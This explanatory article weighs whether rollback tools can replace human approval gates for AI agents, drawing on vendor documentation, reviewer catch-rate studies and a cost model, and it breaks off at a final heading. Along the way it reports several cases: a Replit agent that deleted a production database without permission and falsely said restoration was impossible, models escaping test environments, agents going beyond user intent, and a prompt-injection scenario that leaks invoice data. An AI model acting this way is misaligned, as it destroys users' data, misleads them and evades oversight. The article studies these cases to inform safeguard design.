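# Whether rollback tools reduce the need for approval before AI agents act

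## Approval before an action and recovery after it

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools to act on files, databases, websites or other services. People use agents to write and run software, update customer records, schedule meetings and send messages. An agent can carry out a mistaken action as easily as a correct one, so many products stop it at certain points and wait for a person to say yes. Such a stop is an approval gate. A different safeguard lets the agent go ahead and keeps the means of putting things back. It relies on a snapshot (also called a checkpoint), which is a saved copy of a system's state, and on rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state, either from a snapshot or by reversing logged changes. Developers, vendors and security agencies disagree about how far good rollback tools reduce the need for approval gates. The question came to public notice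 in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's database without permission, an episode described in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*

### How an agent acts

A language model produces text, and other software has to act on that text for anything else to happen. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the model a list of operations, such as a database query, a file write or an email, and specifies what information each one needs. When the model's output contains a request for an operation, the developer's program runs it and returns the result. The model then produces either another request or a final answer. Each request is a tool call, and a long task may involve many.

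The model only requests operations, and a separate program runs them. Before running one, the program can always hold the request, refuse it or pass it to a person, which is how approval gates work. These gates also interrupt the system, though its main selling point is that it can work without interruption. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from five countries, describes agentic systems as intended to operate without continuous human intervention.

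### One deletion under two safeguards

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for one toolkit for building agents, describes an agent asked to archive and then delete old customer orders in a company's database. The agent makes three tool calls at once. The call that only reads data runs immediately. The other two pause for approval. One would write an archive file, and the other would run the database command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2025-01-01'`, which removes every order created before 2025. A person sees the tool's name and the exact command, then approves or rejects the call. If the person rejects the deletion, the orders stay in the database and the agent receives the refusal, with a reason if the person gave one. For some tools, the person can also correct the call before it runs, for instance by changing the recipient of an email.

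The approval gate requires a person's attention whenever a call comes up, and that person must judge the proposal before anyone has seen its result. In LangChain's sample code, the agent proposes to write an archive file containing a single order, and the message "Deleted 42 rows" appears only after the command has run. These are placeholder values, but a real reviewer would have to catch this kind of mismatch by comparing two requests and knowing roughly how many old orders the company has. The gate also takes up the reviewer's time on every such call, including the correct ones. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, observe that one ordinary programming task can bring up dozens of approval prompts.

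Without the approval gate, the command runs and the orders are deleted. Whether they can be recovered depends first on what someone set up beforehand. Replit's *Data recovery* describes two arrangements for a production database, the live database that holds customers' data. One keeps a continuous history, for seven days by default, and can restore the database to any second in that period. The other takes one full snapshot a day, around midnight. Neon, a database company, recommends saving a snapshot every time an agent modifies an application.

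To restore from the continuous history, a person with the right to edit the database opens its settings, enters a date and time just before the deletion, and confirms. The service then replaces the live data with the data from that moment. This undoes the deletion but also removes later work from the live database, meaning legitimate changes made after the agent's error, such as new customer orders. If a company had only the nightly snapshot and the deletion happened at three in the afternoon, it would lose the whole day's orders. Replit tells users to double-check the time they enter, because after a restore from the continuous history they can go further back but not forward again.

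Recovery's main attraction is that it requires almost nothing of a person while the agent behaves well. When the agent makes a mistake, recovery requires more of a person than an approval gate does. Someone has to notice that orders are missing before the seven-day recovery window ends, work out when the damage happened, and decide whether getting the old orders back is worth losing the new ones. Until that is done, the company has to operate without the missing orders.

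Recovery still requires a person's judgment, but shifts it from a proposed command to the results of a command that has already run. In *GoEX*, an early design for software that runs agents' actions and can undo some of them, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call these two checks "pre-facto" and "post-facto" validation and treat people as the final judges in both.

### Automated checks and confinement

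Two other safeguards often accompany approval and recovery, and it is easy to credit one safeguard with the work of another.

An automated check uses a rule or a model, instead of a person, to allow or block an action before it runs. A simple rule might block any deletion command that lacks a condition limiting which rows it removes. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second language model reviews actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. By default, it blocks actions such as deployments to live systems and mass deletion in cloud storage. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar automatic reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent, that approves certain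 requests without a person.

Many products also use rules to decide which calls a person reviews. With LangChain's toolkit, a developer can write a short rule that lets database reads run without review and holds every other database command for a person's decision.

An automated check runs before the action, like an approval gate. If it recognizes the mistaken deletion, the orders stay in the database and nobody needs a snapshot. A product can therefore drop most of its approval prompts without offering any rollback, because a model reviews the actions instead. A fall in the number of prompts alone does not show that recovery has replaced approval. Anthropic does not present its check as a full substitute for a person, and it advises against relying on auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations.

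Confinement limits what the agent can reach. If the agent's database login permits only reading, the agent can't delete an order, even if someone carelessly approves the deletion. Codex runs its commands inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that fixes which files the agent may change and whether it may use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for this feature, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. The agent works within the boundary without asking.

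Confinement reduces the number of approval requests, as rollback is meant to, but it does so by limiting the damage an agent can do. It does not undo that damage. For example, an agent that can write to only one folder can still ruin everything in it.

Most products combine several of these safeguards. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. They found that 16 let users limit what the agent could reach and 15 asked for approval during a run, so at least ten did both. This overlap makes it hard to tell from any one product's record how much the approval gate contributes to its safety or danger.

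### The rollback boundary

Every rollback tool covers only some systems. Its rollback boundary is the set of systems whose state it can both save and restore. It needs both abilities, because a log of every change to a record is of little use for rollback if nobody has the authority to restore the old version.

Some file edits can be undone. When Claude Code changes a file with its editing tools, it keeps a copy of the earlier version, which the user can restore by choosing an earlier point in the session from a menu. But the tool can restore only what it records, which may be much less than everything on the machine. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the rewind doesn't cover files the agent changes through shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), even when those files are in the same folder.

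Replit's rollback can mislead users in a similar way. Rolling back to one of the agent's checkpoints restores earlier versions of the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but Replit makes clear that it doesn't change the production database. Somebody who used it after losing live customer orders would get the old code back but none of the orders. What a checkpoint saves also varies between products. LangChain's approval gate relies on a checkpoint that saves the agent's progress so that it can resume after a person has answered, but that checkpoint doesn't include a copy of the orders table.

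Once an email reaches someone else, it is outside what a rollback can restore. Patil and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is asked to write to a user's boss but sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. The user can restore their own mailbox to its earlier state, but the message is still in the other person's mailbox, and that person may have read it. Some email services let a sender recall a message for a short time, but after that the sender cannot unsend it.

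A change or disclosure outside the rollback boundary is an external side effect. One tool call can have effects on both sides of the boundary. If deleting an order also triggers a cancellation notice to the customer, restoring the order does not retract the notice. Rubrik (2025), a data-security company, launched Agent Rewind to undo agents' changes to applications and data. But the company's general manager for AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo.

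### Three claims about recovery

Someone who recommends rollback tools for agents may be making any of three claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

- Full replacement: recovery makes approval unnecessary.
- Selective replacement: recovery makes approval unnecessary for some classes of action.
- No replacement: recovery is useful, but it leaves the need for approval unchanged.

The sections below test all three positions, which lead to different decisions about a command to delete old orders. Under full replacement, the command runs and the company relies on its snapshots. Under no replacement, a person reviews the command however good the snapshots are. Under selective replacement, someone must first check facts such as whether the database history is on, how long it is kept, and whether deleting an order triggers anything that a restore won't undo.

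Few writers have argued in print that undo can replace prior approval entirely. Patil and colleagues come closest. They want agents to work with limited human involvement, most of it after the fact, and they present undo as the main reason a user could accept this. For actions that can't be reversed, they rely on confinement instead, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. They also concede that the risk of acting first and checking later would be unacceptable in many applications.

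There is more support for letting rollback replace approval for only some actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. Their default gate requires human approval for the three classes that are hardest to reverse. For the other two, which cover reading and changes that can be restored exactly, it adds no approval step and leaves the product's existing permissions in force. They do not treat reversibility as a measure of how serious an action is or whether the agent has the authority to take it. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, combines snapshots for changes within the system's own domain with human approval for irreversible actions outside it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it warrants before it runs.

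The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is closer to the view that rollback should not replace approval. The agencies list mandatory human approval and reversibility after execution as separate control points in the same workflow. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, quotes the guidance as also recommending human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, with "deletion of critical records" among the examples. Under that criterion, backups matter only to the extent that they reduce those consequences. The agencies don't specify whether a tested backup would reduce them enough to allow a deletion without human approval, so their position leaves some room for rollback to replace approval for certain actions.

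Commercial writing tends to blur the three claims. *AI agent backup protection for enterprise data*, from the data company Snowflake, argues for backups and audit trails by contrasting autonomous agents with "a human-in-the-loop on every keystroke", which it calls expensive. Approving every keystroke surely is expensive, but hardly anyone proposes it. The realistic alternative is to require approval for a few kinds of action, and the expense of approving every keystroke doesn't show whether those few approvals are worth keeping. Similarly, a demonstration that a tool can restore a deleted table supports the claim that recovery is useful, which all three positions accept, but doesn't show how often a human reviewer would have stopped the deletion.

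## The argument that recovery can replace approval

Patil and colleagues made the first full case for using recovery in place of prior approval in April 2024, when they presented GoEx. Most of them worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and one at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. They argued that a model's output is hard to check before it runs because much of it is code, and even programmers find it hard to work out what unfamiliar code will do. Running the code and looking at the result is often much easier. They compared this to baking a cake, where tasting it is probably a better test than checking the recipe.

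Reviewing an agent's action after it runs makes sense only if a mistake would do little harm, so GoEx pairs undo with what the researchers call "damage confinement". How strictly the agent is confined depends on the risks each user will accept. A user might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address, for instance, but not let the agent deal with their bank.

### How GoEx undoes an action

Saving the whole system after every action takes a lot of storage and computing. Patil and colleagues therefore propose commit points. The software groups related actions and saves the state only at the boundary of each group, and users can go back to one of those boundaries. Users can also ask for atomicity, meaning a task either finishes completely or leaves the system as it was. For example, if an agent moving customer records from one table to another fails after copying them but before removing the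 originals, the software removes the copies, so nobody has to sort out a half-finished move.

GoEx has two ways to undo changes to a database. In the first, the language model writes a reversing command along with the original command, and GoEx tests the pair on a small mock database. Other people can keep using the real database in the meantime, but the undo works only if the model wrote the reversing command correctly. The second uses a database transaction, a standard feature that keeps changes provisional until someone commits them. The database guarantees this undo, but this method is slower and other users may have to wait.

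The transaction method, GoEx's most reliable way to undo a change, also requires a person's approval. The user must commit the change before it becomes permanent. This is a better time to approve it than before the command runs, because the user can look at the changed data instead of predicting it from the command's wording.

Messages are harder to undo. To take back a message sent on Slack, a workplace chat service, GoEx looks for a reverse call in a table. If it finds none, the language model writes one. "Delete a message" isn't a complete reverse of "send a message", because the call must also specify how many messages to delete. GoEx records whether each reversal worked, so in principle the model can get a given kind of call wrong only once. The researchers acknowledge that this is not guaranteed, and they let developers fill in the table in advance.

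GoEx could make deleting an email reversible by saving a local copy first, but it can't undo sending one. The researchers suggest read-only access instead, which would prevent the assistant in their own example from writing to the user's boss at all. A user who wants the email sent still has to check it first or accept the risk.

Patil and colleagues call their preference for checking results "somewhat philosophical", and they present a design but no experiment comparing the two ways of checking. They also concede that, for an audit report, checking the process may be better than checking the finished product. A report can look sound even if the auditor skipped much of the work.

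### A rule from interface design

The preference for undo over confirmation is much older than language-model agents. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), David Platt criticized the boxes that ask computer users to confirm what they have just asked for. He argued that people see so many of these boxes that they click Yes without thinking, and that repairing the few errors that happen takes less effort than interrupting everyone every time.

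Aza Raskin, an interface designer, turned the same preference into a slogan two years later in his *A List Apart* article "Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo". He argued that closing a window and clicking OK become a single habitual gesture, so by the time users realize what they have done, their work is gone. Raskin didn't think a more demanding warning would help. The game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting the character, and he argued that this draws attention to the typing and away from the decision. He preferred Gmail's approach of deleting an email at once and displaying a link to restore it.

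The point about habit applies directly to agents, since someone who has approved fifty harmless commands is likely to approve the next one as well. Otherwise, the comparison with confirmation boxes is weaker, because a reviewer can learn something from an approval gate. It shows them a command that a model wrote and that they may be seeing for the first time, whereas a confirmation box tells people almost nothing new about a command they have just given.

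The other difference is how soon people notice a mistake. One of Raskin's readers, defending the rule, wrote that people who wrongly destroy their work almost always realize it within a second or two. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight won't notice its mistakes that quickly. Another reader described accidentally deleting other people's text in a shared editor, and asked what undo should do if somebody had already typed something new in the same place. The same problem comes up all the time when agents work on company databases.

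### Who makes the argument now

The plainest current statement of this argument is in the documentation for Cline, a coding agent, which says that "Checkpoints make auto-approve practical". The auto-approve setting lets the agent edit files and run commands without asking. The documentation recommends turning it on, letting the agent finish, reviewing the final result and rolling back if something is wrong. Salesforce's *Checkpoints*, the documentation for a similar feature in its Agentforce coding tool, likewise advises people to use auto-approve "more confidently" because they can always roll back.

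Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, holds that coding agents will make mistakes and must therefore run on infrastructure where every operation is reversible, according to *Make AI More Accurate, or Make Mistakes Cheaper* (2026), a commentary on coding tools. The commentary traces this position to Replit's customers, many of whom can't program. They can't read a list of code changes, so asking them to approve one would stop few mistakes, but they can see at once whether their app still works. The argument is stronger here than in any other setting where companies make it. In *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, Replit goes further and promises customers that they "never have to worry" about losing their work, which is hard to reconcile with its warning that a checkpoint rollback doesn't change the production database.

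Rubrik sells a product called Agent Rewind, but two of its executives, Richard Cassidy and Kavitha Mariappan, do not propose that customers drop approval altogether. In *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience*, Cassidy, a security executive, argues that monitoring tools and guardrails leave open what a company should do after a mistake. He also wants companies to give agents as few permissions as possible. In SC Media's *AI plans are being approved. Recovery plans are not*, Mariappan calls for human oversight from the first day of deployment.

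*Agentic AI needs an undo button*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, argues that companies in general should let recoverability determine how much autonomy an agent gets. It opens with security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models got out of the test environment and reached outside systems. OpenAI's models reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, where an undo button at OpenAI could not have restored anything. These incidents therefore support withholding autonomy where recovery is poor more than they support granting it where recovery is good.

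Most of these advocates have a commercial interest in the argument. Rubrik sells recovery tools, and the makers of coding agents benefit when their products interrupt people less. Their documentation is good evidence of how they want customers to work, but it doesn't compare losses with and without an approval gate. CJ Combs, a consultant whom IT Brew interviewed, combines recovery with approval. He wants a way to recover data wherever an agent can run destructive commands. When he set up a scheduling agent that might book a meeting with the wrong person, he added a step that shows the proposed schedule with the prompt "Are you sure?"

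### What the argument assumes

The full argument needs five premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

- Approval catches few mistakes. Paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports, but people who face fewer and clearer requests may do better.
- Results are easier to judge than proposals. Some mistakes, like the skipped work behind an audit report, don't show in the result.
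- People notice mistakes in time. Patil and colleagues themselves warn that feedback on an agent's work can come late, after other work has come to depend on the error.
- Reversal is complete and cheap. Even a backup company, in HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5*, warns that undo isn't enough if it erases legitimate later work.
- Most actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 203 tools that change something and provisionally labelled 115 of them irreversible, although this counts tools and not how often agents use them.

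Unlike the other premises, the premise about approval counts against approval gates even if no rollback exists. If reviewers catch very little, a company might do better to replace them with an automated check. The premise that most actions are reversible matters only for full replacement, because under selective replacement a company can keep a gate in front of the irreversible actions, however many there are.

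### What a gate is worth

These premises can be combined in a simple calculation for a single action that an agent proposes. The action has a chance p of being wrong, and L is the loss if the mistake stands. A review by a person costs h and stops a share d of wrong actions (the catch rate). If a wrong action runs, there is a chance q (the recovery rate) that someone notices and reverses it before the full loss occurs. Each reversal costs R, including staff time, downtime and any later work it erases.

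With no safeguard at all, the expected loss is pL. A gate reduces this to p(1 − d)L but adds the cost of the review, h. The gate is therefore worth

pdL − h

Rollback changes what a mistake costs once the action has run. A share q of mistakes now cost only R, and the rest still cost L, so the average cost is qR + (1 − q)L. Putting this average in place of L gives the value of the same gate when rollback is available:

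pd[qR + (1 − q)L] − h

Subtracting the second value from the first shows how much rollback lowers the value of the gate:

pdq(L − R)

If nobody can reverse the action, q is zero and rollback does not reduce the gate's value. When q is above zero, rollback removes a fraction q(L − R)/L of the losses that the gate would otherwise prevent. Neither p nor d appears in that fraction, so it is the same for a careful reviewer and a careless one. But whether the remaining benefit covers the cost of the review still depends on how careful the reviewer is.

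Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, that a mistake costs $10,000 if it is never reversed, and that a review costs $1, about a minute of work at $60 an hour. Suppose also that people reverse 95% of mistakes in time, at $200 each. A mistake that gets carried out then costs $690 on average instead of $10,000. The table gives the expected cost per action, counting both mistakes and reviews. Only the 13.6% catch rate was measured. Every other input is illustrative, including the 90% catch rate for a more careful reviewer.

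| Safeguards | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Approval gate only | $87.40 | $11.00 |
| Rollback only | $6.90 | $6.90 |
| Both | $6.96 | $1.69 |

With the 13.6% reviewer, the gate is worth $12.60 per action without rollback and −$0.06 with it, so the review costs slightly more than it saves once the company has good rollback. Advocates of replacing approval with recovery have this case in mind. With the 90% reviewer, rollback reduces the gate's value from $89.00 to $5.21, which is still five times the cost of the review. If the action is sending an email that nobody can recall, q is zero and the gate keeps its full value of $12.60 or $89.00, depending on the reviewer.

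The result for the weaker reviewer is very close to break-even. With the other figures unchanged, the gate pays for itself again if the recovery rate falls below about 94.5%, and at 90% it is worth $0.60 per action. A company that wants to drop the gate on these grounds needs a good estimate of how often its staff notice and reverse mistakes. Staff also have to know that they can restore the data. In the Replit incident, a company spokesperson acknowledged to IT Brew that the agent had wrongly told the user that restoring the database was impossible.

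### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The formula includes a cost for every review at the gate but no cost for recovery until a mistake occurs, even though somebody has to watch for mistakes all the time. SC Media reports that 81% of IT and security leaders in a Rubrik survey said that auditing and monitoring agents takes more time than the agents were meant to save. People also need monitoring to discover that they should roll something back, so this finding is not in itself a reason to drop approvals. In the example, rollback alone costs $4.10 less per action than a gate with the 90% reviewer, so the gate would be cheaper if monitoring for rollback cost more than that.

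The formula also treats errors as independent. An agent that misreads an instruction may repeat the mistake across hundreds of records, and a reviewer who catches the first one can stop the rest. An error can also destroy the means of recovery. Snowflake warns that one agent mistake can delete a production database and its backups, and for that mistake q is zero even if the average is high.

An approval gate helps only with the mistakes that a reviewer would catch, so its value depends on the recovery rate for those mistakes. If reviewers mostly stop glaring errors that somebody would have noticed within minutes anyway, that rate might be 99%, and the gate with the 90% reviewer would be worth only $1.68. If reviewers stop errors that tend to escape notice later, the rate might be 80%, and the gate would be worth $18.44. A company could estimate the rate by recording which rejected actions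 its monitoring would have picked up.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose that one wrong action in a thousand does $5 million of irreversible damage. This raises the average cost of a mistake that runs from $690 to about $5,690. Even the gate whose reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes is then worth $6.74 per action, if the reviewer catches these disasters at the same rate. The case for the gate is stronger still for a small company, because one disaster could put it out of business before its costs average out.

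### Taking more risks because undo exists

So far p has stayed at 1% whether or not rollback is available. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a position paper on how agents pass permissions to one another, challenges that assumption. In some systems, every step of a task has a compensating step that runs if something fails. Because these steps quietly clean up errors, the paper argues, agents can guess, act and fail more often. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take greater risks when someone else bears the consequences. Here the developer gains speed, while others pay for the computing that constant rollbacks use and bear the added risk. The paper proposes a lasting reputation record for each agent that would worsen after every rollback, even one that restored everything perfectly.

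The paper offers an argument but no measurements of agents, though there is some experimental evidence about people. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) had people solve a sliding puzzle and, for some of them, made only the undo operation harder to use. Those people planned more and found shorter solutions. In two further experiments, one with another puzzle and one with a task resembling office work, a delay after each step had similar effects. It seems reasonable to expect people to plan less when undo is easy, although supervising an agent differs from solving a puzzle.

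Vendors advertise this change in behavior as a benefit. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* promotes checkpoints as a way to take on "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". A Rubrik executive quoted in Deccan Herald's *Rubrik launches Agent Rewind to undo mistakes made by agentic AI* (2025) expects rewinding to give Indian companies the confidence to experiment. They may well be right about the benefit. Platt praised undo because it lets people learn a program by trying things. The formula includes only losses, so it leaves out any gains from bolder attempts.

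The amount of extra risk that would cancel the savings depends on which gate rollback replaces. In the example, a company that replaces a gate using the 13.6% reviewer with rollback alone has a net saving until the error rate reaches about 12.7%, nearly thirteen times its starting level. If the gate uses the 90% reviewer, the net saving disappears once the error rate passes 1.6%.

Both thresholds assume that people can reverse 95% of the additional mistakes. The danger is greater if users get used to letting an agent run freely on files they can restore, and then give it the same freedom with email. If that habit raised the error rate for emails from 1% to 2%, the expected loss on each unreviewed email would rise from $100 to $200, and rollback would recover none of it.

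## How many dangerous actions human approval catches

The 13.6% catch rate in the cost example comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would become the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, with no code or projects of their own at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

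Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (14%) refused the dangerous command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check blocked the same share throughout the session.

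Anthropic also found that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused just six that the check allowed. For commands like these, a tired reviewer adds almost nothing to a good automated check. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 with the check alone, which raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### What a hired tester doesn't know

A person using an agent on their own work knows what they asked for and what they meant, which the automated check often gets wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company's engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who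 says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

The user can answer that question at once, unlike a hired tester with no plans for the code, so the experiment leaves out the main advantage a real user has over the check. Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so approval prompts do sometimes work. Anthropic conceded in the same post that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

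The setting may have lowered the human rate in another way, since people who believe nothing in a test environment can be harmed have little reason to refuse anything. Other features of the design should have raised the rate, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look routine. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

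Anthropic was also promoting the product that won the comparison. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's results on prompt injection, in which someone tries to divert an agent from its user's task by planting instructions in content the agent reads.

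### What a 97% approval rate shows

A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier post, and takes this as a sign that many people click without looking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the proportions at OpenAI. In its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, 720 needed permission to go outside the sandbox, and an automated reviewer approved 713 of those. If only 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who never reads them approves 100%.

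The ways people avoid prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many of them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that allow certain shell commands, and many of those rules let the agent run any Python program, so it can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had done the same. People seem to become more permissive with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions.

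Developers describe the same habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, developers are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

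Too many prompts can therefore leave a user with no approval step, even for the few commands that need one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those cases the user had set the agent to run without asking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind researchers, who expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down until they approve actions without scrutiny.

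### Harm in real sessions

Evidence from real work would be more persuasive, since testers in a laboratory have little to lose. Anthropic offers some from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it use their data, and had a model grade each one from 0 to 10 on two scales. The first scale measured how serious the harm was. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude harm that users had requested.

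Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated check. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, though, which aren't a random sample of all sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode's share of serious cases falls even when the amount of harm stays the same. Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a live database may keep manual approval on because the work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

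### Independent studies of reviewers

Researchers outside the companies have measured higher catch rates, under conditions that made mistakes easier to catch. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each of the 18. Another group saw only the ten actions that a model passed on to them, which included all seven that went beyond the user's request.

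In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much information the approval prompt showed. The table includes their results for the least and most detailed prompts.

| Study and type of review | Reviewers | Wrong actions among those shown | Wrong actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
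| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing consequences | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, actions passed on by a model | 44 | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |

Participants in both independent studies saw a suspicious request at every second or third prompt, which gave them good reason to stay alert, and their sessions ended before fatigue could have much effect. Real users may see hundreds of harmless prompts between two dangerous ones. The "wrong" actions also differ in how dangerous they are. Most of Yan's participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but was hardly dangerous. Excluding that action, the group that reviewed everything stopped about 68% of the wrong actions.

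Catch rates vary, so a company can't assume that 13.6% applies to its own reviewers. In the earlier cost example, a review pays for itself alongside good rollback once the reviewer catches about 14.5% of mistakes, and every rate in the table except Anthropic's is well above that.

Rates can also fall very low when people don't expect trouble. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. With only a static notice about possible risks, participants noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases. Alerts that interrupted the work raised this to 25%. They helped most where checking was easy, as with search results, and much less where it meant going through a travel itinerary in detail. Noticing a deception is a different task from approving a command, but the participants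 were concentrating on the job, as a busy developer would be.

### When the prompt leaves out the danger

Paying attention doesn't help if the approval prompt lacks the information a reviewer needs. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so even a careful reviewer who sees only this request would probably say yes.

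Participants approved far fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. They approved 55% when they saw a plain prompt and 32.5% when they also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. A redesigned prompt, which stated the combined effect of those steps in one place, lowered the figure to 24.2%. This last improvement is uncertain because the estimate is also consistent with no difference from the log.

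With the better prompt, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people found the work considerably more demanding. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. Half a minute of concentrated reading is reasonable before a company sends its accounts to someone, but too much to ask dozens of times an afternoon for commands that mostly list files or run tests.

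### Which reviews to keep

The case for removing frequent, low-stakes prompts is strong, because people stop reading them and many eventually switch them off along with the prompts that matter. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and contrasts a system that asks about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. Every unnecessary question uses up attention the reviewer might need later for a dangerous action.

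The same evidence supports keeping some reviews. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap is unrelated to danger, because a plan gives people more to disagree with and they may simply prefer another approach. But the high rejection rate shows that they aren't approving plans by reflex. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Similarly, when Yan's participants had to approve every action, 88% allowed the call to the airport but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels.

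Yan's study suggests that asking less often doesn't by itself make approval more effective, at least within a session as short as this one. The second group faced ten prompts instead of 18 and stopped no more of the unrequested actions. A third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The study's design can't show why their approval rate was higher.

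An agent may not follow the plan a person reviewed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies weren't correspondingly better at stepping in once a problematic action was visible. A company that requires approval of a plan to tidy a database may therefore still want the agent to stop again for approval before deleting anything.

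### A check before the action is not a rollback

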